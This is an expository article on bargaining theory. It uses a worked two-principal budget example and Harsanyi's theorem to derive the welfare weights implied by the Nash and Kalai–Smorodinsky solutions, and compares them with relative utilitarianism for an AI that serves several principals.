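# Welfare weights implied by the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions

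## Bargaining problems and what it means to weight the parties

A bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies rules for selecting one agreement, given what the parties could achieve together and what each would have if the talks failed. John Nash proposed one standard rule in 1950, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in 1975.

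An agreement that either rule selects usually also maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The weights in that sum are the implied weights, which measure how much a unit of one party's utility counts relative to a unit of another's at that agreement.

How to weight the parties is a practical question for AI systems that act for several people or groups, called principals. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), for example, models an AI agent with several principals and ranks strategies by the sum of the principals' payoffs. This sum gives every principal a weight of 1, but whether it treats them equally depends on how one measures their payoffs.

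### The feasible set, the fallback and the ideal point

Suppose an AI must choose one policy for two principals. Each principal has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the principal always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took this idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and noted that preferences determine the function except for its zero point and unit. The functions u and 3u + 10 represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences.

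Every policy gives a pair of expected utilities (u₁, u₂), which is a point on a plane. The AI can also randomise between policies. Tossing a fair coin between two policies gives the point halfway between theirs, and other odds give the other points on the segment joining them. The feasible set consists of all points that a policy or a lottery over policies can produce. Lotteries make this set convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points.

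The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of this set, where neither principal can do better without the other doing worse. The disagreement point, or fallback, d = (d₁, d₂) gives the utilities the principals get if they reach no agreement. A principal's gain, g, is its utility at the agreement minus its utility at the fallback.

The disagreement point is a modelling choice. In *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, Narahari (2012) lists several candidates: the payoff each side can guarantee itself even if the other tries to minimise it, the payoffs at some natural equilibrium of the game without an agreement, or the payoffs that result when each side chooses its threats rationally.

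The ideal point, a = (a₁, a₂), lists the highest utility each party could get while the other gets at least its fallback. It normally lies outside the feasible set, because the policy that is best for one party is seldom best for the other.

### A budget and two principals

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates these definitions with a numerical example about dividing a pie, which could equally be a budget that an AI splits between two principals. Principal 1 is risk-neutral, so a share x of the budget gives utility x. Principal 2 is risk-averse, and a share y gives utility √y. Principal 2 therefore values a guaranteed quarter of the budget as much as a 50% chance of all of it, since √0.25 = 0.5.

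Principal 2 gets whatever principal 1 does not, so the frontier is u₂ = √(1−u₁). It starts at (0, 1), where principal 2 has everything, and curves down to (1, 0). If the principals cannot agree, neither gets any money, so the fallback is (0, 0). Either could receive the whole budget, so the ideal point is (1, 1). Tossing a coin for the budget gives (0.5, 0.5), which is feasible but wasteful because an even split gives (0.5, 0.707), which is better for principal 2 and no worse for principal 1.

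### The two rules and the axiom that separates them

The Nash solution is the feasible point, at or above the fallback for both parties, that maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution is the frontier point at which every party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

In a drawing, it is the place where the straight line from the fallback to the ideal point crosses the frontier.

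If x is principal 1's share of the budget, the Nash solution maximises x√(1−x). The derivative is zero when 2(1−x) = x, so principal 1 gets two thirds. The KS solution requires x = √(1−x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, so x ≈ 0.618. Principal 2 therefore receives a third of the money under Nash and about 38 per cent under KS.

| Point on the frontier | u₁ | u₂ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to principal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
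| Even split of the money | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1.207 | 0.354 |
| KS solution | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.236 | 0.382 |
| Nash solution | 0.667 | 0.577 | 1.244 | 0.385 |
| Largest plain sum | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| Everything to principal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule is justified by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) compares the two sets of axioms, which have three in common. The agreement must lie on the frontier. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties must get the same utility. If someone changes the zero or unit of a party's utility, the agreement must change only by that same conversion.

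Nash's remaining axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves their agreement unchanged. Nash argued that two people who regard a bargain as fair within a large set of options should be willing to rule out the options they were not going to take. Narahari adds that any rule that maximises a fixed measure of social gain, with the fallback held constant, satisfies the axiom, since removing lower-scoring options never changes the maximum. Demuynck calls the axiom controversial. The usual objection is that an unchosen option can still support a party's claim, because giving up a very favourable option is a concession.

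Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leaves exactly one solution. They replaced Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with an axiom that Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, calls individual monotonicity. Suppose the options improve so that, for every utility principal 1 might demand, principal 2 can have at least as much as before, while principal 1's ideal stays the same. Then principal 2 should not end up worse off. Demuynck's proof needs this only when both principals' ideals stay the same.

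No rule can satisfy both lists of axioms. In the budget example, suppose a regulation forbids giving principal 1 more than 70 per cent. The Nash solution stays at two thirds. The KS solution moves towards principal 2 because principal 1's ideal has dropped from 1 to 0.7, even though neither solution gave principal 1 more than 70 per cent before the regulation.

### Why a frontier point has weights

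For any two positive weights, w₁ and w₂, we can look for the feasible point with the largest weighted total, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. Points with the same total lie on a downward-sloping straight line, and higher totals correspond to parallel lines further out. The largest feasible total is on the outermost line that still touches the feasible set. The point where they touch must lie on the frontier, because any point that was better for one principal and no worse for the other would have a larger total.

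Conversely, any point P on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the two principals' utilities. The points that both principals would prefer to P fill the quarter-plane above and to the right of it, and none of them is feasible. The feasible set and this quarter-plane are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line separates them. This line passes through P and is called a supporting line. It cannot slope upwards, since it would then cut into the quarter-plane, so its equation is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = constant, with neither weight negative. The entire feasible set lies on the other side of the line from the quarter-plane, so P maximises w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ over the feasible set.

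Grasmair (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer*, proves the same result algebraically for objectives to be minimised, and shows why it needs convexity. With the objectives x + y and 2 − x² − y² on a square, every point on the four edges is Pareto-optimal, yet positive weights select only corners. Similarly, an AI that could not randomise might have some efficient policies that no weights would select.

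The slope of the supporting line gives the ratio of the weights. A small step along the line raises principal 1's utility by Δu₁ and lowers principal 2's by Δu₂, with w₁Δu₁ = w₂Δu₂. Hence w₁/w₂ = Δu₂/Δu₁, so the weight ratio equals the steepness of the frontier at P, which is the rate at which principal 2 loses utility as principal 1 gains it.

For the budget, the steepness is 1/(2√(1−u₁)). It equals 1 at (0.75, 0.5), which is why the plain sum peaks there. At (0, 1) the steepness is one half, so principal 1 can have any weight up to half of principal 2's and still receive nothing. At (1, 0) the curve is vertical, and the only weights that select this point give principal 2 zero. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) gives the same example on a disc and proves that no efficient point requires a zero weight when the feasible set is a polytope,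 a shape with flat sides and corners. An AI that chooses among finitely many policies and lotteries over them has a polytope as its feasible set, so every efficient choice it makes is selected by some weights that are all positive.

Corners bring a different complication. A line can tilt around a corner without entering the set, so a range of weights can fit the same outcome. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack can swap nine objects, and the Nash solution has Bill give a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Maximizing a weighted sum gives each object to whoever has the higher weighted value for it, so Nash's list of values determines which weights reproduce this trade. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so it goes to Bill only if his weight is at least a third of Jack's. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it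 goes to Jack only if Bill's weight is at most half of Jack's. Every ratio between a third and a half gives the same trade, so the outcome alone doesn't determine a single ratio.

Conversely, all points on a straight stretch of the frontier share one weight ratio, so the weights do not determine which point to choose. In Nash's case with money, the parties can pay each other in something they all value linearly, which makes the whole frontier a straight line, or flat frontier. The Nash solution then splits the profit equally, even though every split maximizes the equally weighted sum of utilities.

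### Harsanyi's theorem

The supporting line attaches weights to a single chosen point. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi attaches them to a whole way of ranking options. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a social observer, whose place an AI with several principals could take. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the result with three assumptions. Every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility. The observer does so too. And the observer respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if somebody prefers the first while nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. Then positive weights exist such that the observer's utility is

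W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b, where b is a constant.

By the indifference condition, two lotteries that give everyone the same utilities have the same value to the observer, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages the individual utilities and W in the same proportions. A function with this property must be linear, apart from a constant. Given the preference condition, the weights can all be chosen to be positive. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later writers supplied correct ones.

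The theorem allows any positive weights, and *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that comparisons between one person's welfare and another's enter through them. The theorem also requires people to share the same beliefs, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out in criticising its use to argue that an AI should maximise a weighted aggregate of human preferences. Mongin and Pivato show that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, an observer who maximises expected utility cannot respect unanimity, except in degenerate cases.

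A bargaining rule supplies weights only for the problem at hand. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms don't guarantee that the weights will stay the same from one problem to the next, whereas Harsanyi's observer uses one set of weights for every problem.

### Weights depend on units

A weight has meaning only together with the unit of the utility it multiplies. Doubling principal 2's utility, so that a share y is worth 2√y instead of √y, does not change that principal's preferences. But the weighted sum that selected (0.75, 0.5) with weights of 1 and 1 now needs weights of 1 and one half to select the same division of money.

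Keeping the weights at 1 and 1 gives a different policy. The sum x + 2√(1−x) is largest at x = 0, so the AI would give principal 2 the whole budget, whereas before it gave principal 1 three quarters. The plain sum therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For the same reason, *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that Harsanyi's theorem cannot deliver equal weights unless the scale of the utilities already means something. Rescaling can always make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies doing so. They also report an older criticism by the economist Amartya Sen, that a utility function built to describe choices between gambles need not measure how well off a person is. On that view, even a large weight does not mean that a person's welfare matters more.

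The Nash and KS solutions avoid the problem because they select the same division of the budget before and after the doubling. The Nash product doubles at every point, so its peak stays in the same place. Under KS, principal 2's utility and ideal both double, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Garrido-Merchán incorrectly describes KS as sensitive to scale. Demuynck's proof uses scale invariance as one of the four axioms that uniquely determine the rule. Only the implied weights change, by exactly enough to cancel the change of unit.

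Another way to remove the arbitrariness is to fix the units first. Relative utilitarianism rescales each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adds the results with equal weights. In the budget example both utilities already run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism selects (0.75, 0.5), which gives principal 1 more than either bargaining solution does.

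## How the Nash solution sets each party's weight

At the Nash solution, each party's implied weight is one divided by its gain, so a party with a small gain has a large weight. The rule favours whoever gains least only in a limited sense.

### Why the weight is one over the gain

The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, g₁ × … × gₙ. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, log g₁ + … + log gₙ, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a larger number has a larger logarithm.

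Write g* for the gains at the Nash solution and g for the gains at any other feasible point. Consider a lottery that selects the other point with a small probability t and the Nash solution otherwise. It changes party i's gain by t(gᵢ − gᵢ*). Near gᵢ*, the logarithm rises by 1/gᵢ* for each extra unit of gain, so the sum of the logarithms changes by about

t × [(g₁ − g₁*)/g₁* + … + (gₙ − gₙ*)/gₙ*].

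The lottery is feasible, so this change cannot be positive. If it were, a small enough t would give a larger product than the maximum. Every feasible point therefore satisfies

g₁/g₁* + … + gₙ/gₙ* ≤ n.

At the Nash solution every term on the left equals 1, so the sum reaches n. The left side is a weighted sum of gains with weights wᵢ = 1/gᵢ*, and the Nash solution maximises it. The Nash solution also maximises the sum of utilities with the same weights, because subtracting the fallbacks lowers every total by the same amount.

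In the budget example, the gains at the Nash solution are 0.667 and 0.577, so the weights are 1.5 and 1.732. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.464 for principal 1 and 0.536 for principal 2. Their ratio is 0.866, which equals the steepness of the frontier at that point. With the unscaled weights, the weighted sum of gains is exactly 2 at the Nash solution, 1.997 at the KS solution, 1.991 at the point with the largest unweighted sum, and 1.975 at the even split of the money.

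The formula also works at corners. In Nash's barter example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so Bill's weight is 5/12 of Jack's, or about 0.42. This falls within the range of ratios that reproduce the trade, a third to a half.

Each principal's weight is the inverse of that principal's gain, so a small change from the Nash solution that raises principal 1's gain by 1 per cent lowers principal 2's gain by 1 per cent. At the even split, moving enough money to raise principal 1's gain by 1 per cent lowers principal 2's gain by only half a per cent, so the product of the gains grows. Percentage changes do not depend on the units in which gains are measured, so the division of the money does not either.

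### Finding the weights and the outcome together

The formula uses the gains at the agreement, so an AI can't calculate the weights until it knows the agreement. Changing a party's fallback, for example, changes its gain and therefore its weight. The AI can find the agreement by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which requires no weights, and then calculate the weights from the gains at that agreement.

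Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining* studies an iterative process for finding the weights. It starts with a guess at the weights and finds the frontier point where weight times gain is the same for both parties. The slope of the frontier at that point gives new weights, and the process repeats. In the budget example, starting from equal weights, principal 1's share goes from 0.618 to 0.689, then 0.655, then 0.672. The share alternates below and above two thirds, and the gap roughly halves each time, so the process converges.

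The procedure diverges on some other frontiers. For frontiers of the form g₁ᵏ + g₂ᵏ = 1, which bulge further outwards as k grows, Matveenko's condition for convergence is k < 2. If k = 3 and principal 2's gain starts out 1.1 times principal 1's, the ratio becomes 0.83 in the next round and 1.46 in the one after. The guesses swing further each time from the Nash solution, where the gains are equal. Only the procedure fails, since the solution exists and is easy to find by maximising the product of the gains.

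The correct weights do not always identify the Nash solution. When the frontier is flat, every split on it maximizes the same weighted sum of utilities, so an AI that used only the weights, without the Nash product, would have no reason to choose the Nash solution over the other splits.

### Where adding up and equal gains agree

Each party's weight is one divided by its gain, so weight times gain is the same for every party. This leads to a second description of the Nash solution, in terms of the utilitarian choice, which maximises the sum of the gains, and the egalitarian choice, which maximises the smallest gain. Both choices require a common unit for the parties' utilities, and changing the rates at which utilities are converted to that unit usually changes both.

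Suppose we rescale each party's utility so that its gain at the Nash solution is 1. In the budget example, this multiplies principal 1's utility by 1.5 and principal 2's by 1.732. By the inequality above, no feasible point then has a total gain above n. The Nash solution reaches n, so it is a utilitarian choice. It is also an egalitarian choice, because every party gains 1 and they could not all gain more without the total exceeding n. So there is always a scale on which the Nash solution satisfies both criteria.

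The reverse is also true, provided that "egalitarian" means that every party gets the same gain. Suppose that on some scale a point gives every party a gain of 1 and also has the largest total gain. Then the average gain is at most 1 at every feasible point. The average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the average logarithm is at most 0 at every feasible point. It equals 0 at the chosen point, so that point maximises the sum of the logarithms and is the Nash solution.

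Without the requirement of equal gains, the result can fail with three parties, though not with two. Suppose party 1 can gain up to 1 whatever the others get, and the gains of parties 2 and 3 satisfy g₂² + g₃² ≤ 1. If we measure party 1's gain in units that make it tiny, it is the smallest gain at nearly every efficient point, so maximising the smallest gain only requires giving party 1 its maximum. The gains of parties 2 and 3 can then be almost anywhere on the quarter-circle, and we can rescale them so that the total is also largest at that point. Only the point where they gain equally, 0.707 each in the original units, is the Nash solution.

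According to Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi first proved in 1959 that a scale exists on which the egalitarian and utilitarian criteria agree. Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, made this agreement a requirement for games in general, holding that an outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. Matveenko credits Menahem Yaari with giving the two criteria their names in 1981.

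In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described the scaling factors as hypothetical exchange rates between the players' utilities. In the budget example, one unit of principal 1's utility exchanges for 0.866 units of principal 2's at the Nash solution. Shapley did not think a theory should start from such comparisons. In the reprinted *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), he called interpersonal comparison a "nonbasic, derivative concept", implicit in the solution.

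Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, doubted that the weights compare utilities at all. They applied Shapley's approach to economies and found that it can treat two agents with identical preferences and endowments very differently. The Nash solution treats two parties in interchangeable positions alike, because its symmetry axiom gives them equal gains and so equal weights. Still, different weights need not reflect different needs. Principal 2's larger weight in the budget example comes from the shape of √y and the unit we measure it in.

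### Bargaining power

The symmetry axiom is the one to drop if some parties should count for more. The result is the asymmetric Nash solution, which maximises

g₁^p₁ × … × gₙ^pₙ,

where the exponents p are positive and add up to 1. The exponent pᵢ is party i's bargaining power. The same calculation as before, with each logarithm multiplied by its exponent, gives the implied weights

wᵢ = pᵢ/gᵢ.

The power is exogenous (set before the bargain), and the gain is endogenous (determined by the bargain).

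John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this family of rules in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). Kalai characterised the family in 1977 using all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, point out that both results describe the whole family, so neither singles out a particular set of exponents.

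In the budget example, if principal 1 has power p, the solution gives it a share of 2p/(1 + p).

| Powers of principals 1 and 2 | Share of principal 1 | Gains | Weight of principal 1 relative to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.400 and 0.775 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 and 0.577 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.750 | 0.750 and 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.889 | 0.889 and 0.333 | 1.50 |

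The weights vary much less than the bargaining powers. In the last row, principal 1 has four times the power of principal 2 but only one and a half times the weight, because extra power also increases principal 1's gain, and a larger gain lowers the weight.

The first row could describe an AI that weights each party by its number of people. If principal 2 is a group of three people who each get utility √y from the group's share, and each person contributes one factor to the product, the product is g₁ × g₂³. Dividing the exponents by four gives 1/4 and 3/4.

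We can also convert in the other direction. If a point maximises a weighted sum with weights w, it is the asymmetric Nash solution with powers

pᵢ = wᵢgᵢ/(w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ),

which is party i's share of the weighted total gain. The largest plain sum in the budget example, at (0.75, 0.5), has weights of 1 and 1, so principal 1's power is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. An AI that always uses equal weights therefore acts as if principal 1 had 60 per cent of the power in this decision, and it may act as if the figure were quite different in the next one. An AI that keeps the powers constant has the opposite property, since its weights change from one decision to the next.

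On a flat frontier, the weights do not reflect power. If two principals with powers of 0.7 and 0.3 divide $100 that they value linearly, they get $70 and $30. Their weights are 0.7/70 and 0.3/30, which both equal 0.01, so anyone who looked only at the weights would think that the AI treated them equally.

Some bargaining models explain where the exponents come from. Anbarci and Sun cite work in which two parties take turns making offers. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches an asymmetric Nash solution whose exponents depend on how heavily each party discounts the future, and the more patient party gets the larger exponent. In other models, a random draw decides who makes the next proposal, and each party's exponent is its chance of being drawn. Anbarci and Sun object that economists who study job search often use unequal exponents while assuming that everyone discounts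 at the same rate, which rules out patience as the justification. An AI's principals may not make offers to each other, and then somebody has to choose the exponents on other grounds.

### A surface of weights

Matveenko separates the fixed part of the weights from the part that varies, using a game with two stages. In the first stage, the parties settle which scales λ an arbitrator may apply to their gains. The admissible scales form a surface,

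λ₁^p₁ × … × λₙ^pₙ = C,

where C is a constant. In the second stage, the arbitrator faces a particular bargain and picks both an outcome and a set of admissible scales so as to make the smallest scaled gain, λᵢgᵢ, as large as possible.

This always leads to the asymmetric Nash solution. For any outcome, the geometric mean of the scaled gains, with the powers as exponents, equals C × g₁^p₁ × … × gₙ^pₙ for all admissible scales. The smallest scaled gain cannot exceed this mean, and equals it when all the scaled gains are equal. The best outcome is therefore the one with the largest Nash product. In the budget example, with equal powers and C = 1, the arbitrator scales the principals' gains by 0.931 and 1.075, and both scaled gains are 0.620. At the even split of the money, the best scales would be 1.189 and 0.841, and both scaled gains would be only 0.595.

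A high scale λ is bad for the party that has it, because the arbitrator can then bring that party level with the others by giving it a smaller actual gain. Each party therefore wants a low scale for itself and a high one for everyone else. To derive the surface, Matveenko assumes that when party j lowers its own scale by 1 per cent, party i accepts an increase of pⱼ/pᵢ per cent in its own. The surface follows directly from this assumption, so the model describes what bargaining power does without explaining why a party has it. A party's weight in the utilitarian sum is its power times its λ, so a party with high power can have a low scale and still have a large weight.

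Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, lets the exponents depend on the outcome. In this family of rules, an arbitrator consults several inequality-averse experts. Each expert scores an outcome by dividing each party's utility by that party's maximum and taking a weighted product of the results, and the arbitrator takes the highest score. The Nash solution, in which the exponents are always equal, is one extreme of the family, and the KS solution is the other.

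### Parties that gain little

With two parties, the Nash solution favours the one that gains less, compared with maximising the plain sum of gains. In the budget example, principal 1 gains more, so it has the smaller Nash weight. Raising that weight to equal principal 2's moves the outcome towards principal 1, from a share of 0.667 to 0.75. Equalising the gains instead lowers the share to 0.618. The same reasoning applies to any two-party bargain, so the Nash solution always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian points.

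Rachmilevitch reports that, for two parties, the Nash solution is the only continuous rule unaffected by changes of unit that always gives each party at least the smaller of its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. No rule unaffected by changes of unit can guarantee this for three or more parties. In a later paper, Rachmilevitch gives a three-party example in which the Nash solution gives one party more than both its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. Suppose the whole budget is worth 4 to one party, 3 to a second and 1 to a third, and each values its share linearly. The utilitarian solution gives everything to the first party, and the egalitarian solution gives each party a gain of about 0.63. The Nash solution gives each a third of the budget, so the second party gains 1.

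All these comparisons use particular units of utility, and "whoever gains least" has no meaning without them. The table below shows principal 1's share of the budget under each rule when principal 2's utility is multiplied by 0.01 and by 100. Neither change affects principal 2's preferences.

| Principal 2's utility | Largest plain sum | Equal gains | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01√y | almost 100% | 1% | 66.7% |
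| √y | 75% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 100√y | 0% | almost 100% | 66.7% |

In the first row, principal 2's weight is about 173 and principal 1's is 1.5, yet principal 2 receives no more money than before. A weight measures how much one unit of gain counts, and principal 2 has very few units to gain. Its weighted gain at the agreement is 173 × 0.00577, or 1, the same as principal 1's. Under equal gains, by contrast, a party that registers only tiny gains takes 99 per cent of the budget.

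The weights also guarantee each party a minimum. Every feasible point satisfies g₁/g₁* + … + gₙ/gₙ* ≤ n. At the point where party i reaches its ideal and nobody falls below the fallback, the other parties' terms are at least zero, so party i's largest possible gain is at most n times its gain at the Nash solution. Each party therefore gets at least 1/n of its largest possible gain, or at least a fraction pᵢ of it when the parties have unequal powers. Rachmilevitch calls the version with equal powers midpoint domination and compares it to choosing a party at random and letting it dictate the outcome. Anbarci and Sun prove that the asymmetric Nash solution with the given powers is the only solution that satisfies both the version with unequal powers and Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

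Under the Nash solution, a party who is hard to please cannot push principal 1 below half of its ideal, but it can still reduce principal 1's share. Suppose that principal 2 cares only about a project that would cost 10 per cent of the budget. The Nash solution funds the project for certain, and principal 1 keeps 90 per cent. If the project costs 90 per cent instead, the Nash solution funds it with probability 5/9, and principal 1's expected share falls to half. Principal 2 is now less likely to get its project, but its expected use of the budget rises from 10 to 50 per cent, so it does not bear the full cost of its expensive taste.

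Whether this indifference to units is fair depends on what the utilities measure. Rachmilevitch defends it as a principle of justice when utility means willingness to pay, since nobody should get a larger share just because the other person's willingness to pay is low. But it also means that the Nash solution treats a principal with an urgent need the same as one with a mild wish if their utility functions have the same shape.

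Awkwardly, a third of the budget depends on whether principal 2's interest in the money is extremely faint or absent. If its utility is 0.0001√y, it still receives a third. If it does not care about the money at all, no division gives it a gain, so every product is zero and its weight would be one divided by zero. The AI would then have to leave principal 2 out of the bargain and give principal 1 everything.

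## How the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets each party's weight

The Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution compares each party's gain, gᵢ, with the largest gain that party could have had, rᵢ = aᵢ − dᵢ, and maximises the smallest of the fractions gᵢ/rᵢ. The Nash solution gives party i a weight of 1/gᵢ, but the KS solution does not give it a weight of 1/rᵢ. With those weights, the weighted sum of gains is g₁/r₁ + … + gₙ/rₙ, and the rule that maximises this sum is relative utilitarianism. In the budget example both largest gains are 1, so both weights of 1/rᵢ are 1. The weighted sum is then largest at (0.75, 0.5), while the KS solution is (0.618, 0.618).

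### Weights from the maximin problem

To find the real weights, we can write the KS solution as a problem with constraints: choose feasible gains and a number t so that t is as large as possible and every party's fraction gᵢ/rᵢ is at least t. The standard method attaches a multiplier λᵢ, which cannot be negative, to each party's constraint and maximises

t + λ₁(g₁/r₁ − t) + … + λₙ(gₙ/rₙ − t).

In this expression t has the coefficient 1 − (λ₁ + … + λₙ). If the coefficient were not zero, changing t could make the expression as large as we liked, so the multipliers must add up to 1. The terms in t then cancel and leave λ₁g₁/r₁ + … + λₙgₙ/rₙ. The KS gains maximise this weighted sum over the feasible set, so the implied weights are

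wᵢ = λᵢ/rᵢ = λᵢ/(aᵢ − dᵢ).

Suitable multipliers always exist when the feasible set is convex and some agreement gives every party a gain.

The ideal point and the fallback determine the denominator of each party's weight, λᵢ/rᵢ. The multiplier λᵢ depends on the slope of the frontier where it meets the KS ray, the line from the fallback to the ideal point. With two parties, the ratio of the weights equals the frontier's steepness s at that point, so λ₁/λ₂ = s × r₁/r₂. In the budget example, r₁ = r₂ = 1 and s = 1/(2 × 0.618) = 0.809, so the weights equal the multipliers, λ₁ = 0.809/1.809 = 0.447 and λ₂ = 0.553. Changing the unit of a party's utility changes rᵢ but not the multipliers.

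A party's multiplier measures how much the fraction that all parties reach would rise per unit of extra utility given to that party. Suppose an outsider gave principal 2 an extra 0.01 units of utility. The AI could then move some money to principal 1, and the common fraction would rise by 0.0055. The same gift to principal 1 would raise it by only 0.0045. Principal 2 has the larger multiplier because raising its utility takes more utility from the other party. At the KS solution, an extra unit for principal 2 lowers principal 1's utility by 1.24 units, while an extra unit for principal 1 lowers principal 2's by only 0.81.

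The gains at the agreement determine the Nash weights, but they don't determine the KS weights, even together with the ideal point. For example, if the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 0), the KS solution is the corner. It maximizes the weighted sum of gains for any ratio of the first party's weight to the second's from 1/2 to 2. If new options move the corner to (1/2, 1), the fallback, the ideal point and the KS solution stay the same, but the ratio must now be 2.

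### Relative utilitarianism

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that when people have preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, applied the rule to bargaining, with each party's utility rescaled to 0 at the fallback and 1 at the ideal. Pivato calls the KS solution "relative egalitarian" because it equalises the rescaled gains that relative utilitarianism adds up.

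*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that scaling over all alternatives makes the rule sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Suppose the AI could also fine principal 1, leaving it with a utility of −1 and principal 2 with nothing. Principal 1's rescaled utility becomes (u₁ + 1)/2, and the sum (x + 1)/2 + √(1−x) is largest at x = 0. Principal 1's share falls from three quarters of the budget to nothing because of a policy that is worse for it than no agreement. Setting each party's 0 at its fallback avoids this, because options that leave anyone below their fallback don't count.

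Pivato derives the weights 1/rᵢ by assuming that an arbitrator is indifferent between all dictatorships, the bargaining rules that give one party its ideal and leave everyone else at the fallback. If the arbitrator ranks rules by a weighted sum of gains, party i's dictatorship scores wᵢrᵢ. Indifference makes these scores equal, so each weight is proportional to 1/rᵢ. Similarly, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Börgers and Choo placed axioms directly on the rate at which a planner trades one person's rescaled utility for another's. Relative utilitarianism sets this rate to 1.

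Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues against both the Nash and the KS solutions. When an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, both rules prescribe a coin toss. But an arbitrator who maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer the toss to both direct awards, because the value of the toss is the average of theirs. Peitler therefore requires that an outcome that is best without lotteries remains among the best when lotteries become available. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets this requirement along with a condition on mixtures, scale invariance, efficiency, symmetry and a weak form of Nash's independence axiom. It ranks the two awards and the coin toss equally.

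Whether this is a defect in the Nash and KS solutions depends on whether a fair arbitrator must give people equal chances or only equal consideration. Peitler defends equal consideration and offers other explanations for the appeal of the coin toss. People may value a public procedure, the arbitrator may need to break a tie, and a toss stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. These explanations don't persuade anyone who thinks the parties are owed an equal chance even when the toss is secret. Peitler's argument also doesn't support fixed weights, since it allows the arbitrator's preference to differ between bargaining problems.

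### Where the Nash solution falls

The three rules use the same fractions gᵢ/rᵢ. Relative utilitarianism maximises their sum, and the KS solution maximises the smallest of them. The Nash solution maximises their product, since dividing each gain by a constant doesn't change which outcome has the largest product. The table shows the three outcomes in the budget example, with weights scaled to add up to 1.

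| Rule | Share of principal 1 | Utilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.618 | 0.618 and 0.618 | 0.447 and 0.553 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 and 0.577 | 0.464 and 0.536 |
| Relative utilitarianism | 0.750 | 0.750 and 0.500 | 0.500 and 0.500 |

With two parties, the Nash solution always lies between the KS solution and relative utilitarianism, a result Rachmilevitch credits to Cao (1982). This is because the Nash solution lies between the egalitarian and utilitarian choices in any units. When both utilities are rescaled so that each party's largest gain is 1, the egalitarian choice is the KS solution and the utilitarian choice is relative utilitarianism. The weight ratios follow the same order, because the frontier gets steeper as principal 1's utility rises.

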